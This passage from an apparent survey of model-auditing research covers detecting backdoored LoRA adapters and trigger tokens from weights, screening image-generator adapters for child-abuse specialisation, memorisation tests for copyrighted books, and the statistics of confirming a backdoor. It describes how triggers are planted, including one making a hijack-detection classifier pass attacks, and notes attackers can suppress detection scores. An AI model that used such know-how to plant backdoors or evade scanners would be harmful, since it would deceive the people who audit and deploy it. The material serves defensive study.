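In the TrojAI rounds, the unsorted version reached AUCs of 0.99 for image recognition and 0.97 for question answering. It reached 0.96 in one object detection round but only 0.52 in another, where the best detector of any kind scored 0.93. The difference may depend on how the evaluators built the models, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which case applied.

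### Statistics of poisoned adapters

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to LoRA adapters. It describes each adapter by 20 numbers, which are five statistics on the weight change in each of one layer's four attention matrices. Two of the five statistics measure the size of the change, and one measures how extreme its individual entries are.

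The other two measure concentration. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of a matrix show how strongly it acts in different directions. If a backdoor is a simple rule linking one cue to one reply, it might appear as a single strong direction. The researchers therefore compute the share of the largest singular value and the entropy of all the shares:

E = σ₁ / Σⱼ σⱼ

H = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σₖ σₖ

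If four singular values are all equal to 2, E is 0.25 and H is 1.39. If they are 5, 1, 1 and 1, E rises to 0.63 and H falls to 1.07. The team expected poisoned adapters to look more like the second case.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters made no mistakes on 50 new adapters of each kind. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the poisoned adapters' training data, which makes this a harder test than many used for other methods.

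The test was also easier because the classifier had seen both kinds of trigger in training, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The result therefore doesn't show that it would recognise a different backdoor, such as an agent's hidden upload. The classifier raised no false alarms on fifty clean adapters, but with so few adapters the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 6%, which would mean hundreds of false alarms in a repository of 10,000.

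### Why the signal fades in larger models

The advantage of small models in TrojAI held even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network on an easy task has many weights that are barely needed, so a backdoor can be spread thinly over them, whereas in a small network it requires larger changes to fewer weights. They add that a larger model has more features to choose from, so finding the ones that matter takes more labelled examples. They warn that the models compared also differed in architecture.

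Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, gives the clearest measurements for language models. The adapters made Qwen2.5 classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another model. A backdoor made it call any prompt harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each of the adapter's 196 weight changes, Lelle computed a size adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

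‖BA‖_F / √(d_in · d_out)

‖BA‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA, which has d_in columns and d_out rows. The detection score was the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. The table gives the scores in units of 10⁻⁵.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Poisoned adapters | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
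| Average shift caused by poisoning | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

On the smaller model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. On the larger model, the shift caused by poisoning was only a quarter as large as the ordinary variation between clean adapters. Most of that variation came from the random seed, which set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Lelle tried 19 statistics on the larger model. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and detected nine of 19 poisoned adapters with no false positives.

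The backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model, where 15 poisoned examples made it work 96% of the time, compared with 31% in the smaller one. A test that ran the adapters with 41 different phrases in front of ordinary prompts still worked on the larger model. With a threshold set on the smaller model, it correctly classified all seven 7-billion-parameter adapters that Lelle tried, one clean and six poisoned.

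The comparison included only four clean adapters at each size, all for one task, and Lelle tested the statistics one at a time. A classifier that combined them, trained on hundreds of labelled adapters, might do better at 7 billion parameters. An auditor would still have to build a separate training set for each base model, and also for each rank, because the threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

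The two adapter studies also point to different signs of poisoning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the weight change was their least informative statistic and that concentration was more useful. In Lelle's smaller model, size perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, while most direct measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. So these classifiers have probably learned what particular backdoors do to particular models, and a high score on one collection of adapters is weak evidence that they will work on another.

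### Finding the trigger token

A classifier of this kind returns only a label. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to read part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model or using poisoned models for comparison.

In the main example, Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for Peru, and the model normally replies with the right one. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's suggestion. The training data also included similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers. A method that only detected unusual openings would probably mistake one of these for the trigger.

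To make a model respond to a phrase, fine-tuning has to change the matrices that process the phrase's tokens. The method therefore measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. This requires a representation x_l[k] of each token k at each layer l. The auditor computes it by running the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by k, and averaging the inputs to layer l. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base.

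The token's raw score is

σ_l(k) = average over the matrices M of ‖ΔW_M x_l[k]‖

where ΔW_M is the change in matrix M. The formula pushes the token's representation through the change and measures the length of the result. Khilar takes the change relative to a clean fine-tune of the same base, instead of the base itself. Subtracting a clean fine-tune removes some of what any fine-tuning would have altered.

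The raw scores are still nearly useless. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary by raw score for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score highly in almost any fine-tune because of how the base model represents them. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range. The auditor trains at least five clean fine-tunes besides the reference, computes the scores for every pair of them, and takes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token. The final score is

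z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose the word "capital" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, and its scores between clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, but its scores between clean models average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 9. Standardising therefore reverses the raw order and ranks "ledger" above "capital". Khilar compared the two rankings on three backdoors and found a trigger token in all three with the standardised scores, but in none with the raw scores.

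The method computes z for the attention and feed-forward matrices in five of the first nine layers and keeps each token's highest value. It discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, then reports the top token. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The auditor can then try phrases containing the word and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

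### Results on new backdoors

Khilar fixed the formula and the rules for choosing layers before testing the method on new triggers. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors (eight SmolLM2 and six GPT-2 medium). The same was true of all six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the original task poorly.

The method did far better than gradient search did in the Trojan Detection Challenge, though the models here were smaller and each had only one backdoor. It couldn't have recovered the three-digit codes in Goel and colleagues' test because it discards tokens made of digits.

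An auditor can make the clean fine-tunes from any harmless data, since they don't have to share the suspect's task, but they need a comparable training recipe. To decide whether a backdoor exists at all, the auditor compares the suspect's highest z with those of clean models. Two of six clean models set off false alarms because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test. However, six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

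A recovered token is useful even if the auditor never works out the whole phrase. In six earlier SmolLM2 models, deleting the token from every incoming prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. In one of the six, where only "ledger" was removed from "Violet ledger:", the attack still worked 23% of the time.

### A trace of the trigger, not the backdoor itself

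The backdoor works even without the weight changes that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method also ranked the trigger first in a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor during further training. A high score is therefore evidence that training affected a token unusually, and the auditor has to run the suspect model with that token to find out whether a backdoor is active. An attacker who knows the scoring formula can also suppress the score during training.

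All the models did the same artificial task with the same payload, and 12.5% of their training examples contained the trigger. Khilar fully fine-tuned the layers but kept the token embeddings fixed, and did not test LoRA adapters. Like other token searches, the method can't identify a style or topic as the trigger, although some words typical of that style or topic might score highly.

The main tests used models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar tried the raw scores on one model with 1.5 billion, where the trigger word "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th, but did not try the standardised scores at that size. Standardising fixed similar failures in smaller models, so it might work here too. But it compares the suspect model with the ordinary variation between clean fine-tunes, and in Lelle's 7-billion-parameter adapters that variation was four times as large as the effect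 of the poison.

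## Testing for illegal or unlicensed training content

An auditor who suspects that someone has adapted an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may not be allowed to check by generating images. The auditor then has to test the model using its weights or internal activations.

### What the law lets an auditor do

In the United States, even an attempt to generate such material is unlawful, whatever its purpose or result, according to Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*. The law makes no exception for testing, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a comparison of US law with that of England and Wales. (The initials in the title stand for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.)

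In the UK, the model file may be illegal too. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an image generator for abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a record of the House of Lords debate, includes the government's explanation that AI-generated abuse images were already illegal, but the fine-tuned models that help people make them were not. In August 2026, the official text marked the section for England and Wales as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force.

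The Act also lets the government authorise organisations to hold these generators for testing. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* mentions separate defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Once the offence applies, other auditors will probably need authorisation before they keep a suspect file. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues said the authorisation scheme was not yet operational.

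### A fingerprint from the weight change

The uploader's description is a poor substitute for running the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 image-generator adapters on a large hosting platform. Only 21% came with detailed training records, and another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also falsify these records.

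The researchers, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for evidence in the weights instead. They start from a simplified adapter that has learned one subject. Its weight change ΔW detects a cue a in the input x and adds a direction w to the output:

ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so that ΔW x = γ (a·x) w

The number γ sets the strength of the effect. The cue might be a trigger word, and w determines what the adapter adds to the image. The leading left singular vector of ΔW, u₁, is the output direction in which the matrix acts most strongly. In this simple case, u₁ is the direction of w.

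Suppose γ = 1, w = (3, 4) and a = (1, 0). Then the rows of ΔW are (3, 0) and (4, 0), and u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling every weight leaves u₁ unchanged. If the uploader picks a different trigger, so that a becomes (0, 1), the rows become (0, 3) and (0, 4), but u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8). The weight change in a real adapter is a sum of several such terms, and u₁ mainly reflects the strongest one.

Africa and colleagues compute u₁ for matrices in the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, has 16 of these layers, and joining their vectors gives a fingerprint of 12,480 numbers. The computation needs no prompt or graphics processor. A simple classifier, trained on the fingerprints of adapters whose subjects are known, then sorts new adapters by subject. All the training examples were harmless, so the team never compared a suspect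 adapter with known illegal ones.

### Age as a stand-in

As a lawful substitute for detecting abuse material, the team tried to detect the apparent age of the people in the training images. They trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and varied the training recipe at random so that the age group could not be inferred from it. They also built a broader test with seven kinds of subject, including birds, landscapes and textures. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the classes.

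| Base model | Age adapters | AUC for age | AUC for seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 300 | 0.993 | 0.976 |
| SDXL | 293 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 150 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

The method worked on all three base models, but each needed its own classifier because the matrices differ in size and number.

Most adapters on a hosting platform have nothing to do with age, so a useful detector must not classify them confidently. When tested on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, the age classifier never gave any age group a probability above 0.7. Its highest probability averaged 0.37, close to the 0.33 of an even split among the age groups. Even with no false flags in this test, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.5%, which would mean roughly 300 false flags in a collection as large as the one surveyed.

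The fingerprint also remained detectable after simple changes to the file. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered the AUC for age only to 0.985, rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered it to 0.990, and rescaling them had no effect. But the researchers found two other evasion methods that worked moderately well, and they withheld the details to avoid helping offenders.

They also trained 60 adapters that showed the age they had learned only when given a trigger word. The classifier's AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.96 for children, where guessing would give 0.5. In another test they mixed pictures of adults and children in different proportions. The classifier's probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child pictures, but passed 50% only when they made up about 55% of the training set. A detector with a 50% threshold could therefore miss an adapter trained on a smaller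 share.

### What the stand-in leaves unproved

An age detector would presumably flag an adapter trained on ordinary family photographs. The test on 627 unrelated adapters doesn't measure this kind of false alarm, which could be common on a public platform. The combination of children and sexual content makes an adapter illegal, and none of the test adapters contained it. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee detection of such adapters. Mai and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, add that the weights may represent illegal content differently from its substitutes, and that offenders may train their adapters in other ways.

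Detection can also get worse when the pictures come from a new source. All the age adapters were trained on one collection of synthetic faces, so the classifier could not have been just telling collections apart, but its performance on other pictures is unknown. For birds, the team had two collections. A bird detector trained on both had an AUC of 0.957, but training on one and testing on the other gave 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction. If age detection dropped as much, it would be far too unreliable to justify removing an adapter automatically.

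### A test on illegal adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on adapters specialised for abuse material. Authorised bodies held the adapters throughout, and the researchers say they never possessed them or any abuse material. The researchers do not disclose where the adapters came from or how anyone verified them, which protects the investigation but prevents outsiders from checking that the adapters were labelled correctly.

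Their method, Gaussian probing, runs the model but never produces a finished picture. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of T steps. The auditor feeds in m samples of noise without a prompt and records the activations of a chosen layer:

Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is the j-th noise sample and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the layer's activation at step t. The average, Φ, describes how the adapted model behaves when given no specific prompt. A classifier trained on these averages then labels each adapter as harmless, adult sexual or illegal.

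The test included 18 illegal adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, along with about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from the public site CivitAI. The classifier caught all the illegal ones, but a method that misses 15% of such adapters would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

On the two Stable Diffusion models, the classifier mistook fewer than 1% of harmless adapters for illegal ones. On FLUX.1-dev the rate was 4.21%, perhaps because security and computing limits allowed only four noise samples per adapter instead of 512. At that rate, a platform screening 100,000 harmless FLUX adapters would wrongly flag about 4,200, and it couldn't lawfully check them by generating pictures. The researchers suspect that some of the flagged adult adapters really were trained on abuse material.

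The illegal adapters and the public ones came from different sources, so the classifier may partly have learned how different communities train. Suriyakumar and colleagues found a similar problem on CivitAI, where adult adapters typically had a higher rank than harmless ones, and a classifier that used the raw weights relied on the size of the weight change. When they rescaled every layer to the same size, that classifier's AUC for adult content fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The fingerprint ignores size, so it should be similarly unaffected.

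Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on their own harmless adapters. The fingerprint did better on age, with an AUC of 0.993 against 0.967, and Gaussian probing did slightly better on the seven subjects, with 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two methods gave an AUC of at least 0.993 on the seven subjects. A platform could compute fingerprints for every upload and run the slower probe only on suspicious ones.

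The legal risks of the two methods may differ. The last denoising step leaves an encoded picture, even if nobody decodes it. Under US guidance quoted by Mai and colleagues, data that "can be converted into a visual image" counts as abuse material. A lawyer would need to judge whether this applies to a temporary result inside a test. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to optimise their noise samples for better detection, because the optimised samples might lead the model to generate abuse images and the attempt might count as intent.

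### "Specialised for" and "trained on"

A high score from either method suggests that an adapter is specialised for a kind of content, but it doesn't identify any picture in the training set. Mai and colleagues treat detecting specialisation and identifying training pictures as separate problems, because a court may need to know about only one of them.

The offence in England and Wales covers generators made with the intention of producing abuse material. Capability alone isn't enough, and many general-purpose models can produce explicit images. Evidence of specialisation could help a prosecutor show intent, as could filenames, advertisements and saved prompts. But Mai and colleagues know of no prosecution that indicates how much specialisation would be enough. A suspect may also have combined a general model with several adapters, none of which is individually specialised for abuse material.

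Another route would be to prove that a model was trained on real abuse images. This matters more in US law, which treats wholly synthetic images differently from images of identifiable children. A large general model may have had a few illegal images in its training set without being specialised for them, and a specialised adapter may have learned from synthetic images. To show that a particular image was in the training set, an investigator normally needs a copy of it, and the available membership tests don't consistently keep false positives low enough for a court. These tests work best on small, overfitted fine-tunes, and many illegal adapters are of this kind.

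Extraction could reveal training images that the investigator doesn't already have, but in this setting it would recreate abuse material. It also rarely succeeds. Mai and colleagues cite a 2023 study of diffusion models that recovered 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated training images. This low success rate is relevant to whether the weights themselves count as illegal images, which is also unsettled. A zip file of illegal images counts because anyone can turn it back into the exact pictures. Model weights usually don't allow this, but Mai and colleagues note that little of the research on recovering images has looked at adapters.

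### The probability of a known passage

With text, the law rarely stops an auditor from generating output, but a test for a known passage doesn't require it. The auditor enters the start of the passage and looks up the probability the model gives to each token that actually follows, given all the real tokens before it. For a continuation of 50 tokens z₁ to z₅₀, the product is

p = p(z₁ | start) · p(z₂ | start, z₁) · … · p(z₅₀ | start, z₁, …, z₄₉)

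One run of the model over the passage gives the probability of each of the 50 tokens in the continuation, and p is the product of these probabilities. If each is 0.97, p is 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.22, so the model would write the continuation word for word about one time in five. If each is 0.90, p falls to 0.005, and at 0.50 it is about 10⁻¹⁵. A long passage of original prose therefore has a high p only if the model is almost certain of nearly every token, which is hard to explain without memorisation.

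In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this test to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They used 50 tokens as the start and the next 50 as the target, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the test, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a target as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one target whose p meets the chosen threshold. The table gives the coverage of two books at a stricter 1% threshold, for models whose training data included both.

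| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Even the largest models had memorised little of most books, including *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, an exception that an average over the whole collection would have hidden. Given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", the same model generated an almost exact copy of the entire first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues argue that such a model may itself be a copy of the book under US copyright law, although courts had not been receptive to that argument.

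To check for false alarms, the researchers tested Llama on books published after its training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came within ten orders of magnitude of the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* it had memorised were widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the words somewhere, but not necessarily from the book. An auditor should rely on passages that appear only in the book, and has to check other records to find out whether the developer had a licence.

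### Close copies and matched controls

An exact test can miss a passage that the model remembers with a small change. If the test considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, as it did here, a single token outside that list makes p zero. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds the probabilities of close variants to that of the exact text. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 0.14, and adding two variants raised the total to 0.36.

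Trying every variant is impossible, but a beam search can find the most probable ones and give a lower bound on their total probability. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from samples alone can take 100,000. With this method, the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as memorised by OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the estimated probability rose from zero to more than 0.85.

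The threshold of 0.1% was a cautious choice, not a calculated one. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calculate it from similar texts that the model cannot have seen. If the auditor scores N such controls, the p-value of a candidate passage is

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 999 controls, two of which score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 3/1,000. If the controls resemble the candidate in everything except membership in the training data, flagging passages with a p-value of at most 0.003 gives a false alarm rate of at most 0.3%. That rate applies to each passage, so an auditor who tests 10,000 passages that were not in the training data should expect up to 30 false alarms.

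For single books, the researchers instead used a later book by the same author as a control and took its highest-scoring passage as the threshold. This method doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate, and it requires first removing from the control any quotations the model has already memorized. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". After the researchers removed such quotations, the thresholds for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below 0.1%.

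By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so an auditor who relied on sampling would have missed most of the memorised text. For older authors there may be no suitable control, because they are no longer writing. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare against. The auditor then has to use a looser comparison, such as other detective fiction, and say so.

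### When short matches mislead

Comparing results with text the model hasn't seen matters most for short passages. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 for the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages, it reproduced 7.54% of those from its training data. The rate was 1.84% for articles written after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from the text being predictable. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

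One dispute over copyright evidence concerns how long a matching passage must be to count. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning three commercial-scale models and prompting them with plot summaries of books that were probably in their earlier training data. It reports that the models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts every match of five or more words, although the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

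The summaries were about half as long as the excerpts and could leak their wording, and the models had 100 attempts at each excerpt. Nobody can tell how much of the figure is memorisation without running the same test on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are real extraction. Cooper published the criticism because prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the work in court.

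### What a low score does not show

A low score is not evidence that a text was missing from the training data. Pythia's training data included the Harry Potter book, yet the book's coverage was 0.4%. The result also depends on how much of the text the auditor includes in the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, measured memorisation in Llama 3.1 was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. An auditor should therefore try longer openings and close variants before reporting that a test found nothing, and even then can't conclude that the developer left the book out.

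The test also needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide. The main alternative is then to sample text from the model, which can still recover heavily memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim copies of two whole copyrighted books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Above all, the auditor must already have the text, because the test can confirm a suspicion about a particular book, private document or poisoned example from a known dataset but can't discover an unknown one. For poison, the result would probably depend on repetition. The upload command in Pallakonda and colleagues' agent appeared in thousands of training conversations and should score highly after the right date. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents weren't repeated this way, so the model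 could have learned to produce gibberish without memorising any particular string.

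## Deciding whether a finding is real

When a scan of a downloaded model returns a phrase that seems to trigger unwanted behaviour, the auditor has to check that the phrase really has this effect and that it doesn't have the same effect on similar models. A phrase that passes both checks is a good reason not to use the model. It isn't enough evidence to accuse the publisher of poisoning, because models also acquire triggers that nobody planted.

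### Ruling out luck

The best of many candidates usually looks better than it is. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each. Suppose that in such a search the payload appears on 5% of prompts whatever token the auditor adds. It will then appear on 7 or 8 of the 150 prompts for an average token, but probably on about 20 for the token with the most appearances.

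When the auditor tests the best candidates on fresh prompts, the lucky token's score falls back to 7 or 8, while a working trigger keeps its score. The auditor should set these prompts aside before the search begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues test their scanner's ten best candidates on fresh prompts.

Testing ten candidates still gives ten chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of candidates. For an overall risk of 5%, each of the ten has to reach a score that luck alone would produce at most 0.5% of the time, which in this example is 16 of 150 fresh prompts. An auditor who relied on the original prompts would have to divide by 24,000 instead, which raises the required score to 23. A trigger that works on 97% of prompts reaches either score, but one that works on 12% would probably reach only the lower one.

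### Comparing with clean models and near variants

Generic safety-breaking inputs pass these tests because they do work, but they work on clean models as well as poisoned ones. The auditor can rule them out by repeating the whole search on a clean control and comparing the best scores. If there is no control, the auditor can use other fine-tunes of the same base model instead, although their training will differ more from the suspect model's.

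If the auditor runs the same search on the suspect model and N comparable clean models, a suspect that is actually clean has a 1/(N + 1) chance of getting a higher best score than all the others. The auditor needs at least 20 clean models to bring that chance below 5%, since 19 give exactly 5%. This comparison needs no separate correction for the number of candidates, because every model went through the same search.

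The auditor should also reword the candidate, shorten it and move it within the prompt. If synonyms work equally well, the model is probably responding to the meaning, as it would to an ordinary instruction. That doesn't rule out a backdoor, since the backdoor for Joe Biden's name also responded to other politicians. Variants mainly help the auditor choose what to test on the clean models. For example, the biology phrase that nearly caused a false alarm in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scan of a Llama 2 model may simply have changed the subject of every answer. If so, other phrases about studying biology would have a similar effect on that model and its siblings.

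An auditor can compare a candidate image patch with others that have the same size and position but different content. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI evaluators did this with traffic signs. In almost every case, small patches of random noise fooled the classifiers less than 10% of the time, but some small plain black patches fooled them more often. A candidate patch that works no better than a black one may only be hiding part of the sign.

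### How many clean models a scanner needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its false alarm rate is f, the chance of that result is (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is 20.6%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above 20.6%.

To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs enough clean models, n, that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299, all without an alarm. If one of them sets off an alarm, the number rises to 473. The clean models also have to resemble the ones that auditors will scan.

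### Most flagged models may be clean

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high when poisoned models are rare. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. A scanner that detects 87.8% of backdoors, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' did for the fixed reply, will flag about 88 of the 100 poisoned models. With a 1% false alarm rate, it will also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models will be poisoned.

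The table gives this percentage for other cases, with the same detection rate.

| Share of models that are poisoned | False alarm rate 20.6% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody knows the true share for public repositories, and it depends on how the auditor chose the model. A file from an anonymous account that someone has already reported belongs in a lower row than a random download. The detection rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 36 successes in 41 models (95% interval about 74% to 95%), all with the same payload.

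A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the repository example, 8% of the models flagged by the first scanner are poisoned. If an independent scanner with the same error rates also flagged a model, the chance that it is poisoned would rise to about 89%. But if the second scanner also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would be only 13%. The confirming test should therefore use a different kind of evidence.

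### Triggers that nobody planted

Agreement between scanners is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems, because several detectors can wrongly flag the same clean model. Across the first 12 TrojAI rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and at most 3% in the other three.

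The evaluators suspected that these models had "natural trojans", weaknesses that arise in ordinary training and work like triggers. For instance, a classifier that has mostly seen sports fields beside schools might mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school. The evaluators didn't confirm this, but they found that in several rounds the flagged models had received more adversarial training than other clean models, and that in one round half of the flagged models came from a single dataset out of 11. A clean control should therefore share the suspect model's data and training recipe as far as possible.

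In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models for natural triggers and found 315, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews made one model classify 90% of them as negative. The researchers attribute most natural triggers to the make-up of the training data, and this one may come from the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

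A high attack success rate does not prove that someone planted a trigger, because natural triggers can be as strong as planted ones. Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made a normally trained classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to one class. Natural triggers were weaker in the TrojAI traffic-sign models, where the evaluators optimised patches of the same size and position as the planted triggers. Apart from patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

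An auditor who wants to accuse the publisher of planting a trigger needs to know whether it arose naturally. A company deciding whether to use the model may not care, because an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just as well as a planted one.

### Boilerplate and ownership marks

A string that recurs in leaked text may also be harmless. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a search for documents memorised by a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear in many files. If a web search finds a recovered string on thousands of unrelated pages, that repetition is probably why the model memorised it, but an auditor should still test whether the string changes the model's behaviour.

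Some recovered strings were planted so that their owner could recognise them. Developers sometimes plant a trigger with a harmless reply to identify their own model, and benchmark authors put a unique string in their files to detect models that have trained on the benchmark. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses a random string of 28 characters, each with 16 possible values, so a chance match is practically impossible. A match shows only that text from the benchmark entered the model's training data or its prompt, not that the model memorised the answers.

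The auditor can ask the publisher to declare any ownership marks before the scan, because a publisher who explains a trigger only after someone has found it is less convincing.

### Why a membership score proves little

An auditor may also want to prove that a developer trained on a particular poisoned example or private document. Membership inference seems suited to this, but it needs a very low false alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) found that most earlier tests did poorly when they were allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of examples that were not in the training data.

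Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish the test's false positive rate for a large commercial model. This is the chance that the test would have given a positive result if the example had been left out and everything else had stayed the same. Measuring it means retraining the model many times without the example, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining.

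Researchers usually test other texts that can't have been in the model's training data, such as articles published after its training. But those articles discuss later events, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts have a different problem, because other web pages can repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without any of the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

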